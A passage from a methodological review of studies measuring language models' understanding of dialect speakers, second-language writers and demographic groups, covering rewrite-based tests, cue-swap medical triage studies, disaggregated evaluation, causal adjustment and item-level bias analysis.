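A separate analysis of three models found that responses mirror a prompt's vocabulary and organisation. Whether this is misreading or accommodation depends on what the user wanted. Someone who writes in simple English may welcome an article summary in the same style, but usually wants a job application to read better than they could write it themselves. A model that produces a plain letter has then missed an unstated part of the request. FABLE includes both summaries and personal writing, but its prompts come from existing chat records, which don't show which style the users wanted.

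The models left out the prompts' spelling and grammar mistakes, which suggests that they don't simply copy a prompt's style. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) similarly found that every model tested favoured a standard English continuation even after AAE text. Yet Zhou, Wan and colleagues found that seven models gave easier-to-read explanations when the question was in AAE. Models can thus use standard grammar and still simplify their explanations, which few users would ask for.

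An experiment could separate the explanations by adding a sentence such as "Write this for a professional reader" to each prompt. If the quality gap closed, the models had understood the task and only chosen the wrong style. If the gap remained, they had either missed part of the request or never been given that part.

### Second-language style and typing errors

People who write in a second language may use unusual grammar, make typing errors, or do both. Liu and colleagues tested the two separately and together. For second-language style they used Trans-EnV, the rewriting tool that sometimes deletes expressions of time, with settings based on eight first languages. Another program added typing errors at three rates. On GSM8K, GPT-5.2 scored:

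| | No typing errors | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 96.8% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| French-based style | 87.4% | 87.2% | 84.4% | 80.7% |
| Arabic-based style | 71.7% | 71.2% | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The effects of the two kinds of change roughly add up. The Arabic-based style alone lowered scores by 25.1 points and heavy typing errors alone lowered them by 5.8, a sum of 30.9. Together they lowered scores by 32.2 points.

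Whether second-language style or typing errors do more harm depends on the task. Second-language style hurt GPT-5.2 more in mathematics and open conversation. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, the style lowered its score by 14.1 points and heavy typing errors lowered it by 25.5. Part of the larger drop may come from the scoring. If an error changes a word that the response must contain, a model that copies the misspelled word will fail a check for the original.

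The losses from second-language style don't establish that a recent model misunderstands less fluent writers, because many of the rewrites damaged the original problems. Two people compared 360 rewrites with the originals, and a third settled disagreements. Depending on the first language, only 60% to 73% kept both the meaning and the information needed for the task. GPT-5.2 answered 72% to 87% of the rewritten mathematics problems correctly. These percentages can't be compared exactly, because the check covered six tests and included only ten original problems from GSM8K, but damaged problems could account for the whole loss. Liu and colleagues therefore describe their results as the effect of the entire rewriting process and draw no conclusions about people who speak English as a second language.

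### Why the results disagree

The main results in points of accuracy, each from one model, are:

| Study | Who rewrote the prompts | Task and model | SAE | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | AAE speakers | Reasoning, GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | AAE speakers | Reasoning, o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Yang | AAE speakers | Reasoning, GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% |
| Pan and colleagues | Rules (AAE) | MMLU, GPT-4o mini | 71.5% | 69.2% |
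| Zhou, Wan and colleagues | Language model (AAE) | MMLU social science, GPT-4 Turbo | 85.3% | 71.1% |
| *EnDive* | Language model (AAE) | GSM8K, DeepSeek-v3 | 89.5% | 60.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Language model (second-language style, average of eight) | GSM8K, GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 77.2% |

The source of the prompts seems to matter most. The three studies that used a language model to rewrite the prompts found losses of 14 to 29 points. When AAE speakers rewrote mathematics problems, half of them from GSM8K, GPT-5.5's score fell only from 94.0% to 92.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the models and language varieties differ, but a ten-fold difference on similar problems is hard to attribute to dialect. Rule-based rewriting also produces small losses, but it does so because it leaves most of the wording unchanged.

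The same dialect can also look harmless or serious depending on how much of a request the task requires the model to get right. In Lin and colleagues' tests, planning problems had the largest average loss, 9.0 points from a score of only 30.2%. These problems combine many conditions, and misreading any one of them makes the answer wrong. In Pan and colleagues' tests, scores on science exam questions barely fell, perhaps because a few key terms are enough to identify the right option.

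It is harder to tell whether newer models have smaller gaps. The gap on ReDial shrank from 11.6 points for GPT-4o to 2.6 for o1, which reasons before it answers. GPT-5.5's gap was 3.1 points, but Yang's changes to the test make that figure only roughly comparable with o1's. When scores are near 100%, a small gap in points can also be a large relative difference in errors. GPT-5.5 got 8.9% of the problems wrong in SAE and 12.0% in AAE, so an AAE speaker would get about a third more errors.

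GPT-5.5 is the newest closed model in these AAE tests. The email study tested a later one, gpt-5.6-terra, but only on other dialects. None of these experiments has tested a model that recent on AAE written by AAE speakers, with a standard English paraphrase as a control.

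## Changing cues about who the user is

Researchers can also change a cue about who wrote a request without changing the request itself. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with messages to doctors. In one, a woman who described herself as "28F, ex-smoker" wrote that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezed, and asked whether she should be worried. Changing "28F" to "28M" makes the writer a man but leaves the question the same. Other tests change a first name or add a statement that the writer is not a native speaker. Emotional tone is a borderline case, because making someone sound anxious or excited means adding words to the request.

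### Why an answer might change

A cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty when swallowing, and asked whether this was a side effect of treatment or something else to be concerned about. A rewrite of the message, meant to sound less certain, changed "difficulty" to "some difficulty" and "a side effect" to "likely a side effect". Physicians wanted to see the patient and order tests in both versions. Four of the five models recommended a visit and tests for the original but neither for the rewrite. They may have misread the request, either by taking the patient's guess as an established fact or by treating the message as only a request for reassurance.

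Sometimes the cue is relevant, and the answer should change. One exam case in the same study describes a tired 19-year-old woman with a haemoglobin level of 11 grams per decilitre. Doctors usually diagnose anaemia below about 12 in women and 13 in men, so the same figure is a larger shortfall in a man. Before swapping genders, Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases containing words such as "pregnancy", "prostate" and "testosterone", but the anaemia case as printed contains none of the listed words. A word list misses cases like this, where the patient's sex changes what a test result means.

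The model may also have applied a stereotype. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) took records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital, swapped each patient's gender and first name, and asked five models to rate how urgently the patient needed care. When the swap changed DeepSeek-V3.1's rating, the female version of the patient got the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the male version. This resembles a known failing of human care. Women with acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, wait longer for evaluation than men with equivalent symptoms. A stereotype is a likely explanation for the model's ratings, but no clinician reviewed the swapped cases, so some of the changes may have been medically reasonable.

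The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Nemotron-3-Super rated the two versions differently in 43.8% of pairs, the most of any model, but it gave the less urgent rating to men only slightly more often than to women. A model whose ratings varied at random would produce much the same pattern. Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating in only 11.7% of pairs, but it favoured men. Rerunning identical text changed the rating only about 0.4% of the time.

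### Medical students and the MedPerturb messages

If a model changes its advice when a cue changes, showing both versions to clinicians can help establish whether it should have. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) contains 800 clinical texts, both originals and altered versions. The researchers altered gender and tone in cancer patients' messages and Reddit posts. They also had GPT-4 turn exam cases into doctor-patient conversations, and then into summaries. Four models and 36 medical students, described in the paper as clinicians, answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed a test or other resource. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

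The study measures consistency rather than accuracy, because it doesn't treat the students' answers as correct. Its measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing a rater's answer to the original helps predict the answer to the altered version. The students scored higher than the models in nearly every comparison, and Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and tone affect models more than people.

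Mutual information is a poor measure of consistency here, because it also depends on how varied a rater's answers are. Three imaginary raters show the problem:

| Share of "yes" answers | Answers that change | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10%, equally in both directions | 0.53 bits |
| 98% | None | 0.14 bits |
| 100% | None | 0 bits |

The only inconsistent rater gets the highest score. The models in MedPerturb almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so their low scores may reflect one-sided answers and aren't evidence that the models changed their answers more than the students did.

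The students' answers also changed a lot when the rewrites used colourful language. On the cancer messages, agreement between students and models about managing at home rose from 38% to 94%. If the models still answered "no" almost every time, the students must have recommended home care in roughly 60% of the original cases and about 6% of the colourful ones.

The rewrites probably caused this. They changed what the patient asked, so the versions aren't matched pairs. In one original, a patient who had nearly fainted asked, "Is there anything I can do to feel better?" The colourful version added a question about going to the emergency room. The uncertain version asked instead whether to drink some water or take a break.

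Changes of format, by contrast, affected students more than models. Students recommended home care over 30% more often after reading summaries, while the models' recommendations hardly changed. But the summaries could leave out facts. In the published example, a 45-year-old man with a rash became "a patient" of unstated age and sex. For this comparison, the study counted the share of answers that changed, so a rater who always said "yes" would look perfectly consistent. The finding that models are more sensitive to tone and people to format therefore depends partly on the use of different measures for tone and format.

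### Physicians and lighter rewrites

*Sense and Sensitivity* improves on this design. Its readers were ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. Its tone rewrites were lighter, with instructions to add at most one or two words of emphasis or doubt per sentence. It also measures accuracy against the majority answer of three physicians who read the original. On the originals, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and individual physicians scored 90.5%.

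A rewrite might still have changed something medically important. To deal with this, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. Averaged over the three decisions, accuracy on those cases changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Colourful tone | Uncertain tone |
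|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o | −1.4 | −2.1 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.6 | −1.5 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.8 | −5.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −9.5 | −11.4 | −14.8 | −16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −13.9 | −15.8 | −13.7 | −13.4 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't describe current products. GPT-4o was fairly steady when gender changed and less steady when tone changed. MedGemma was also steady, but it got only 74.2% of the originals right.

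DeepSeek's losses are harder to attribute to any particular cue, because they were almost the same for four different changes. Something common to all the rewrites, such as being written by GPT-4o, could have caused the losses. Including a neutral rewrite, like the controls in the email study, would have tested this.

The physicians' answers look steady in the table partly because of how the cases were selected. The filter removed cases in which the physicians' majority answer had changed, which were between 9% and 27% of the total, depending on the decision and the rewrite. Some of those changes may reflect ordinary disagreement between physicians, since no physician read two versions of the same case. Having a second panel read the original messages would show how often the majority answer changes even when the message is the same.

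The models recommended both too much care and too little. Overall, most of them recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. When a patient with stomach pain sounded less certain, all five models began recommending tests that the physicians thought unnecessary, but similar hedging made four of them withhold care from the patient with trouble swallowing. A model can therefore make serious errors in individual cases even if its overall rate of recommending care stays the same.

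Most differences between women's and men's cases were not statistically significant. The main exception was MedGemma, whose decisions about whether a patient should come in were 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men. After the gender swap, its accuracy was still 5.5 points lower on the cases that had originally described women and now described men. If the gender cue had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it, so differences between the cases themselves are a better explanation.

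### What a human comparison can settle

When physicians give the same advice for both versions of a message and a model doesn't, the altered version probably still contained what a competent reader needed, so a faulty rewrite is a less likely explanation. But Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer doesn't prove that two messages are medically equivalent. For example, a physician might want to see both patients, but one of them much sooner.

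The comparison also can't detect a bias that physicians and models share. If both underestimate women's symptoms, the model will look as good as the physicians. The scoring could even penalise a correct answer. Suppose physicians wrongly tell a woman she doesn't need a visit, and a model recommends one when the same message appears to come from a man. The study would count that recommendation as an error, because it uses the physicians' answer to the original message as the standard for both versions. Researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the same kind of judgement, such as what later turned out to be wrong with the patient.

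### The objection that gender and race are not switches

Changing a cue about the user and comparing the outcomes works like an audit study, in which researchers might send employers matched applications under different names. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes such studies as widely considered a gold standard for detecting discrimination.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the usual interpretation of counterfactual tests is wrong. Her title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy, who is Black, wears make-up to see how people in New York treat a white man. On the usual interpretation, only his race changes, so any difference in treatment is the effect of race. Kohler-Hausmann replies that race is not a separate trait like skin colour. Slavery, segregation and other social practices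 created racial categories, which shape how people interpret everything else about a person. Two people can't be identical apart from race if an observer sees the same clothes, speech or behaviour differently in each.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary society that believes in witches. An onlooker sees a woman with warts and a pointed hat wave a stick and move her lips, and perceives a witch casting a spell. Without the warts and hat, the same movements look like a woman talking to herself. A researcher who removes the warts and hat therefore changes both who the onlooker thinks the woman is and what the onlooker thinks she is doing.

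The argument also applies to sex. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) criticises diagrams that show sex as a separate cause of, say, a student's choice of department, as though sex would mean the same thing without its links to such choices. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that counterfactual fairness tests may rely on an incoherent theory of what social categories are.

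In medicine, misreading and stereotyping are hard to separate because a stereotype can cause a misreading. Young and Matthews cite research that found women's reports of pain are more often put down to psychological causes than men's. A model that has learned this pattern may take "my chest hurts" as a sign of anxiety when a woman says it and of heart trouble when a man does.

In a reply that Kohler-Hausmann discusses, the statisticians Greiner and Rubin propose studying the decision-maker instead of the candidate, so that the cause is the race the decision-maker perceives at a particular moment. A test of a language model can support a still narrower claim, about the effect of replacing certain words in a text. If the researcher changes nothing else in the prompt, all else is equal, because the model receives only the prompt. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can measure the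 effect of mere exposure to cues, but call this "a different study" from one about perceiving a social category.

The narrower claim holds despite the objection, but it doesn't extend to gender or race in general. Greiner and Rubin's approach assumes that it doesn't matter how the decision-maker perceived the category. Young and Matthews's results suggest that for some models it does. When they changed the stated gender but not the name, Gemini-3-Flash no longer favoured either sex, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave women the less urgent rating 1.57 times as often as men. A test that swaps only "female" and "male" would have missed the bias in Gemini. It also wouldn't measure what happens to women in general, who may describe their symptoms differently from men.

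### When a cue test bears on understanding

A changed answer is evidence of an understanding gap if the cue is irrelevant to what the user wants but leads the model to act on a different request. The medical studies don't establish the second condition, because the models answered fixed yes-or-no questions about care instead of replying to the patient. Those answers don't show how the model interpreted the message.

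Researchers could find out by having the model restate each message in a separate run. If it describes the two swallowing messages differently, for example by treating the side effect as confirmed in one of them, it has probably misread the hedged version. If its descriptions match but its advice differs, the cause is more likely its medical judgement or its view of the patient.

A cue test can also miss a gap in understanding. A model may give the same answer whether a message is marked "28F" or "28M" and still misunderstand patients who word their messages differently from those in the test.

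## Splitting results by group

In a disaggregated evaluation, the researcher chooses the groups, assigns each request to one, chooses a measure of success, computes it for each group and compares the results. The requests can be ones that people worded themselves, so the evaluation can find gaps that a swapped cue or a rule-based rewrite would miss, but the researcher has less control over what else differs between the groups. Barocas and colleagues set out the choices this involves. They cite an earlier paper for the term, the one that proposed model cards, which are short documents in which developers report how a model performs. They also compare the practice to clinical trials, whose results the US Food and Drug Administration requires to be broken down by race, gender and age.

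Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, split results this way for a customer-service agent running on GPT-4o. They recruited white Americans who said they spoke SAE and Black Americans who said they spoke AAE. Each participant received instructions for four shopping tasks, such as returning an order, and wrote their own messages to the agent. A task succeeded if the agent left the shop's database in exactly the right state and gave all the information the instructions called for. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with SAE speakers and 39.4% with AAE speakers. The gap remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

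Both groups drew their tasks from the same pool, so the gap can't come from one group having harder tasks. But the gap is in task success, which falls as much when a participant forgets part of the instructions as when the agent misreads a message. Race and dialect also coincided completely among these participants, so the result can't show whether race, dialect, or something else associated with them caused the gap.

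The overall gap was 11 points, but it was 8 points among people aged 18 to 34 and 19 points among those over 54. The older AAE group had only 22 members. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for groups that combine traits, such as dialect and age, because an overall gap can hide these differences.

The choice of measure also matters. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models, and found that a model's rank could change substantially between age groups. Those rankings measure preference, which may have little to do with whether the models understood people's requests. Barocas and colleagues also advise reporting failures, because readers tend to treat all scores in the high nineties as equivalent.

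### Deciding who belongs to which group

Researchers can ask people which group they belong to, use official records, or infer membership from other information. Asking is usually better than using records, which may list a category the person rejects. But chat logs rarely include people's answers, and a person's self-reported group doesn't show how they wrote a particular message. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), for example, describes a collection of texts mostly by African American speakers, some of which contain no features of African American English.

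Grouping by message instead of by person can also mislead, because people adapt to the system. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) found that English was overrepresented in 2024 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot in countries whose main languages the models of the time handled poorly. A person who gave up on Swahili and switched to English would count as an English user, so a comparison by language would miss some of the people the system served worst.

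Location is a weak guide to dialect. In the speech data used in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), a classifier labelled only 2% of the recordings from southern US states as AAE.

Other studies infer the group from the text. *Vernacular?* (2024) describes a detector that learned which words are typical of AAE by linking tweets to the demographics of the places they came from. It scores each text for AAE and for the language it associates with white, Hispanic and Asian Americans. Such methods identify people imperfectly. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.729 for recognising African American users, which means that a randomly chosen African American user would score higher than a randomly chosen other user about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

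When a group is rare, most of the texts that even an accurate detector flags can be false positives. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of texts in African American English (AAE) and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 2% of all texts are in AAE, then out of 10,000 texts it correctly flags 190 and wrongly flags 490, so only 28% of the flagged texts are in AAE. If the system being tested understands 75% of AAE requests and 95% of the rest, it will appear to understand about 89% of the flagged group, and the 20-point gap will look smaller than 6 points.

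That calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to whether the system understands the request. But a detector most easily finds texts with many dialect features, and a chatbot may also misread those texts most often. The gap measured for the flagged group would then be larger than the gap for AAE speakers in general. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) studied a related method, which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. It showed that assigning people to a group whenever the estimated probability passed a cut-off could exaggerate the disparity, and that the size of the error depended on the cut-off.

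*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that many common measures of disparity generally can't be worked out when group membership is inferred only from proxies such as neighbourhood. Suppose half of a neighbourhood's residents belong to group A and half to group B, both groups send equally many requests, and the system understands 85% of all the requests. It might understand 85% of each group's requests, or 100% of A's and 70% of B's, or the reverse. Counting more requests from that neighbourhood would not narrow the possibilities.

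Inferring group membership also raises ethical concerns. Barocas and colleagues point out that it imposes labels on people, and that treating an observable feature as the mark of a group can stigmatise its members. Some people may not want anyone to evaluate their group at all.

### When groups ask for different things

Suppose a system understands 95% of easy requests and 70% of hard ones, whoever sends them. Group A sends mostly easy requests and group B mostly hard ones:

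| | Easy requests | Understood overall | Understood if 60% were easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Group B | 40% | 80% | 85% |

The overall scores differ by 10 points, although the system understands both groups equally well on requests of equal difficulty. The last column removes the difference by giving both groups the same mix of requests:

adjusted rate = (common share of easy × group's rate on easy) + (common share of hard × group's rate on hard)

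Different mixes of easy and hard requests can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose 40% of group A's requests were easy, compared with 80% of group B's. If the system understood 95% of A's easy requests and 70% of A's hard ones, but only 85% and 60% of B's, both groups would score 80% overall, even though B would be 10 points behind on each kind of request.

Different groups ask for different things. In Daepp and Slaughter's data, people in poorer countries used Copilot more for schoolwork and people in richer countries used it more for leisure. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that needs such as health, religion, translation and earning money online varied among users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026), an analysis of conversations with its model Claude, found that coursework was most common in the poorest countries. It also found that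 Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Success rates could therefore differ between countries even if Claude understood everyone equally well.

A later report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), compared newer users with people who had signed up at least six months earlier. The longer-term users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. Among people doing the same narrow kind of task, the difference was about 3 points, so the mix of tasks explained some of it. Further adjustment for factors such as the model and the user's country raised the difference to about 4 points. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and these adjustments wouldn't remove any bias in its judgement.

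When the gap between groups varies with difficulty, the adjusted gap depends on which common mix of easy and hard requests is used. Suppose the system understands 95% of A's easy requests and 70% of its hard ones, against 90% and 60% for B. The adjusted gap is 6 points if both groups are given A's mix and 8 points if both are given B's. Both figures are valid, but the second is closer to what B's members experience because it weights easy and hard requests in the proportions they send.

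A group may also have too few requests of some kind to support a reliable rate. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, avoid giving those few requests a large weight. They reweight the whole population to match one group's mix, then compare the result with the group's actual score:

difference for B = B's rate − Σ (B's share of each kind of request × everyone's rate on that kind)

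In the table's example, the rates for everyone combined are 95% and 70%, which average 80% when weighted by B's mix of requests. B's actual rate is also 80%, so the difference is zero. When there are many kinds of request, analysts often use a regression model to make this adjustment.

### When adjustment hides a real gap

The arithmetic is the same if "easy" and "hard" in the table become "long" and "short". In this version, the system understands 95% of long prompts and 70% of short ones, and the two groups want the same things. But people in group B tend to write briefly, so only 40% of their prompts are long, compared with 80% of group A's. Adjusting to a common mix of lengths again gives both groups 85%.

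This time the adjustment has hidden a real gap in understanding. The system understands B's members less often because of how they write, and it doesn't help them that the gap would vanish if they wrote like A's members. The researcher can't tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone, and has to know whether the factor is a separate difference between the groups, as the subject of a request may be, or part of how the group's way of writing affects the result. Prompt length, spelling and formality can all be part of that effect, whether the groups differ by social class or by dialect.

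In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a face recognition system may do worse on some genders because it handles certain hairstyles badly. They consider it reasonable to attribute that disparity to gender, since the link between gender and hairstyle isn't a coincidence, but accounting for hairstyle helps to find the cause. A chatbot study can likewise report the gap between groups without adjusting for prompt length, then adjust for it to see how much of the gap length explains.

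Researchers sometimes avoid adjustment by testing only one kind of request. This makes the groups easier to compare but can miss the gap. Barocas and colleagues note that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light would understate the disparity. Testing only simple questions would have had the same effect in the email study.

### What even the best possible model would get wrong

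Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to work out which gaps to expect. They study models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. In some of their graphs, the outcome causes the evidence, as a disease causes symptoms. By analogy, a person's intent causes the wording of a request, and the model has to infer the intent from the wording. Two groups can then differ in two basic ways:

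- Label shift: the groups have different intents but word each intent in the same way.
- Presentation shift: the groups have the same intents but word them differently.

With either kind of difference, groups can score unequally even when the model is optimal, meaning it makes the best possible guess from the information it has. Suppose shoppers on a jacket's page want either to ask about that jacket or to search for others. Some type only "machine washable jacket", which could mean either. The model understands all other wordings.

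Under label shift, both groups use this ambiguous wording for 20% of their questions and 50% of their searches, but questions make up 80% of group A's requests and 40% of group B's. The groups send the same number of requests. Across both groups, the wording more often means a search, so the best single policy is to treat it as one. The model then misclassifies 20% of questions and no searches.

Under presentation shift, 60% of each group's requests are questions. Both groups use the ambiguous wording for half of their searches, but A uses it for 20% of questions and B for 40%. Treating it as a search is again the best single policy. The results are:

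| Share of requests understood | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift, one policy for everyone | 84% | 92% |
| Label shift, best policy for each group | 90% | 92% |
| Presentation shift, one policy for everyone | 88% | 76% |
| Presentation shift, best policy for each group | 88% | 80% |

If two groups differ only in how often they have each intent (label shift), and the model interprets the same wording the same way for both, reweighting them to the same mix of intents removes the gap. At 60% questions, both score 88%. This no longer works if the model uses the person's group, which it might know from an account profile or earlier messages. Such a model would treat the ambiguous wording as a question from group A and a search from group B. This raises A's score on its own mix of intents, but after the same reweighting A scores 80% and B 88%.

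With presentation shift, reweighting by intent doesn't change the scores, because both groups already have the same mix of intents. If the model learned how B's members write, their score would rise from 76% to 80%. The remaining 8 points come from wording that is ambiguous even to a model that knows the group perfectly, so only more context or a clarifying question would help. Seshadri and colleagues' experiment resembles this case, since they assigned both groups tasks from the same pool.

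Under label shift, a terrible model that ignores group membership would still show zero difference after reweighting, because it would misread each intent equally often in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their adjusted comparisons can't necessarily separate errors that a better model would avoid from errors that no model could avoid.

They also note that when the wording almost always reveals the group, adjusting for it explains away any difference in performance, because there are hardly any prompts that both groups would write. This is an extreme version of the mistake with prompt length.

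### Who is missing from the data

People whom a chatbot misunderstands may stop using it, so their later requests never enter the records. Suppose a system understands 95% of group A's requests and 80% of group B's, but half of the requests it would misunderstand are missing from each group's records. The recorded rates become 97.4% and 88.9%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 8.5. It shrinks further if people in group B give up sooner.

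Common ways of collecting conversations can skew which users a study includes. Daepp and Slaughter excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, which made sense for describing regular users, but using the same rule to compare success rates would drop people who left after a few failures. The conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT* came from 1,252 people who chose to donate them. Anthropic acknowledges that its long-standing users may have stayed because Claude worked well for them.

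Whether a researcher can correct for missing data depends on why it is missing. Pfohl and colleagues consider an optimal model that knows each person's group and was trained on incomplete data. They show that it still works for the whole population if inclusion in the data depended only on the group or only on the evidence the model sees, but it may fail if inclusion depended on both the group and the outcome. Researchers can't detect this failure from the recorded data without assumptions about who is missing, so reweighting that data can give a precise estimate for a population other than the one they meant to study.

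### Whether a test item measures the same thing in each group

Even with the right people and the right mix of requests, a test item may not work equally well for everyone. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the standard condition for comparing groups on a test, measurement invariance:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Test-takers of equal ability should have the same expected score on an item, whatever their group. When they don't, psychologists call it differential item functioning. For example, a mathematics question about cricket might be harder for Americans than for Indians who are equally good at mathematics. A difference in average scores alone doesn't show differential item functioning, because one group may be better at mathematics.

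In most chatbot tests, the models are the test-takers and the requests are the items. The "groups" are versions of the test, such as one in Standard American English (SAE) and one in African American English (AAE). An item functions differently if it is harder in AAE than expected from the model's general ability in AAE.

Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they estimate it from items that they assume work equally well in both groups, called anchors. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show how a bad anchor distorts the result. Take five items, three of which are equally hard for both groups. The fourth and fifth are easier for group B by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale, where a difference of 0.8 turns a 50% chance of success into 69%. If a researcher wrongly uses the fifth item as the anchor, the numbers change as follows:

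| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | B's average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct anchor | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | unchanged |
| Item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 higher |

Now the three sound items look biased against B, and B looks more able than it is. Both rows predict identical answers, so no amount of response data could show which is right. One remedy is to assume that most items are sound and choose the scale that minimizes the total of the differences. That recovers the first row here, but it would fail if most items were faulty.

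Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this kind of analysis to two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and they used a version of Global MMLU with 400 questions in seven. About 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, took each test. As anchors, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They then checked whether each remaining item was harder or easier than expected relative to English:

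| | Items that shifted, average | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34% to 63% |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21% to 69% |

Among these items, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest share on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. These results show that the average gap between two versions of a test can poorly describe what happens on individual items. The models tested were small and the groups were languages, so the percentages don't show how many requests would shift between dialects of English, or for the largest current models.

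The method also can't detect a problem that affects every item equally. If translation made all the questions, including the anchors, harder by the same amount, the change would look like lower ability in that language. If a careless rewrite made every AAE request slightly vaguer, models would appear to understand AAE less well, and no item would stand out.

Removing every item that shifts would be a mistake in a test of understanding. Wallin and Huang stress that a flagged item needs inspection and isn't necessarily unfair. An analysis of item functioning might flag Pan and colleagues' questions with "it" in place of "there", but deleting them would remove some of the best evidence that the model misreads AAE. Speakers of the dialect can help decide which items to keep. If they also find a flagged request unclear, the item is faulty, but if they understand it at once, the model has probably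 misunderstood it.

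## Test sets written by communities and by researchers

Dialect speakers can write a test's requests as well as check them. The more they decide, the closer the test comes to what people really ask, but the less a researcher can hold fixed when comparing groups:

| How the requests arise | What contributors decide | What the researcher still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers rewrite researchers' questions | Wording | Content, task and correct answer |
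| Speakers word a set task | Wording and details | Task and correct outcome |
| People donate requests they have made | Wording, details and task | Which requests to use and how to score them |
| A community chooses the tasks and defines success | All of these, and what counts as success | Which system to test and how to collect results |

Speakers who only screen prompts have even less influence. For *DialectGen* (2025), a test of image generators and similar systems, 17 dialect speakers judged whether proposed prompts were plausible and had the intended meaning. They rejected 35.9% of 6,552 prompts. Screening removes bad prompts, but it can't add requests the researchers never thought of. The AAE speakers who reworded ReDial's problems had more influence because they added their own idioms, but the researchers had still chosen every problem.

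### Wording a set task

In *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a task and the answer a model should give, then wrote the missing part of the prompt, such as a food review that should lead the model to predict a particular star rating. The 124 participants, who included native and non-native English speakers, wrote over 12,000 prompts. Several people from each group worked on every set of items, so the researchers could compare different wordings of the same task. But participants also chose the content, so one person's review may be harder to rate than another's for reasons unrelated to fluency.

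The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and wording alone made little difference to them. On tasks with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o scored 94% for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers, and the other models' gaps were no larger. On the food reviews, GPT-4o did better for non-native speakers, predicting the intended rating for 84% of their reviews and 77% of native speakers'. When it misjudged a native speaker's review, it overrated the product about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for non-native speakers.

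The reviews measure understanding almost directly, because the writers knew which rating they meant to convey. They show that an understanding gap doesn't always favour the group with the more standard English. However, the reviews are only one of ten tasks, and native speakers may have written subtler ones.

Labeling users as non-native speakers affected accuracy much more than the users' wording did. When Reusens and colleagues told the models to respond as if to a non-native speaker, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on non-native speakers' prompts fell from 87% to 63%. Its accuracy was also 63% on native speakers' prompts with the same label, so the label caused the drop.

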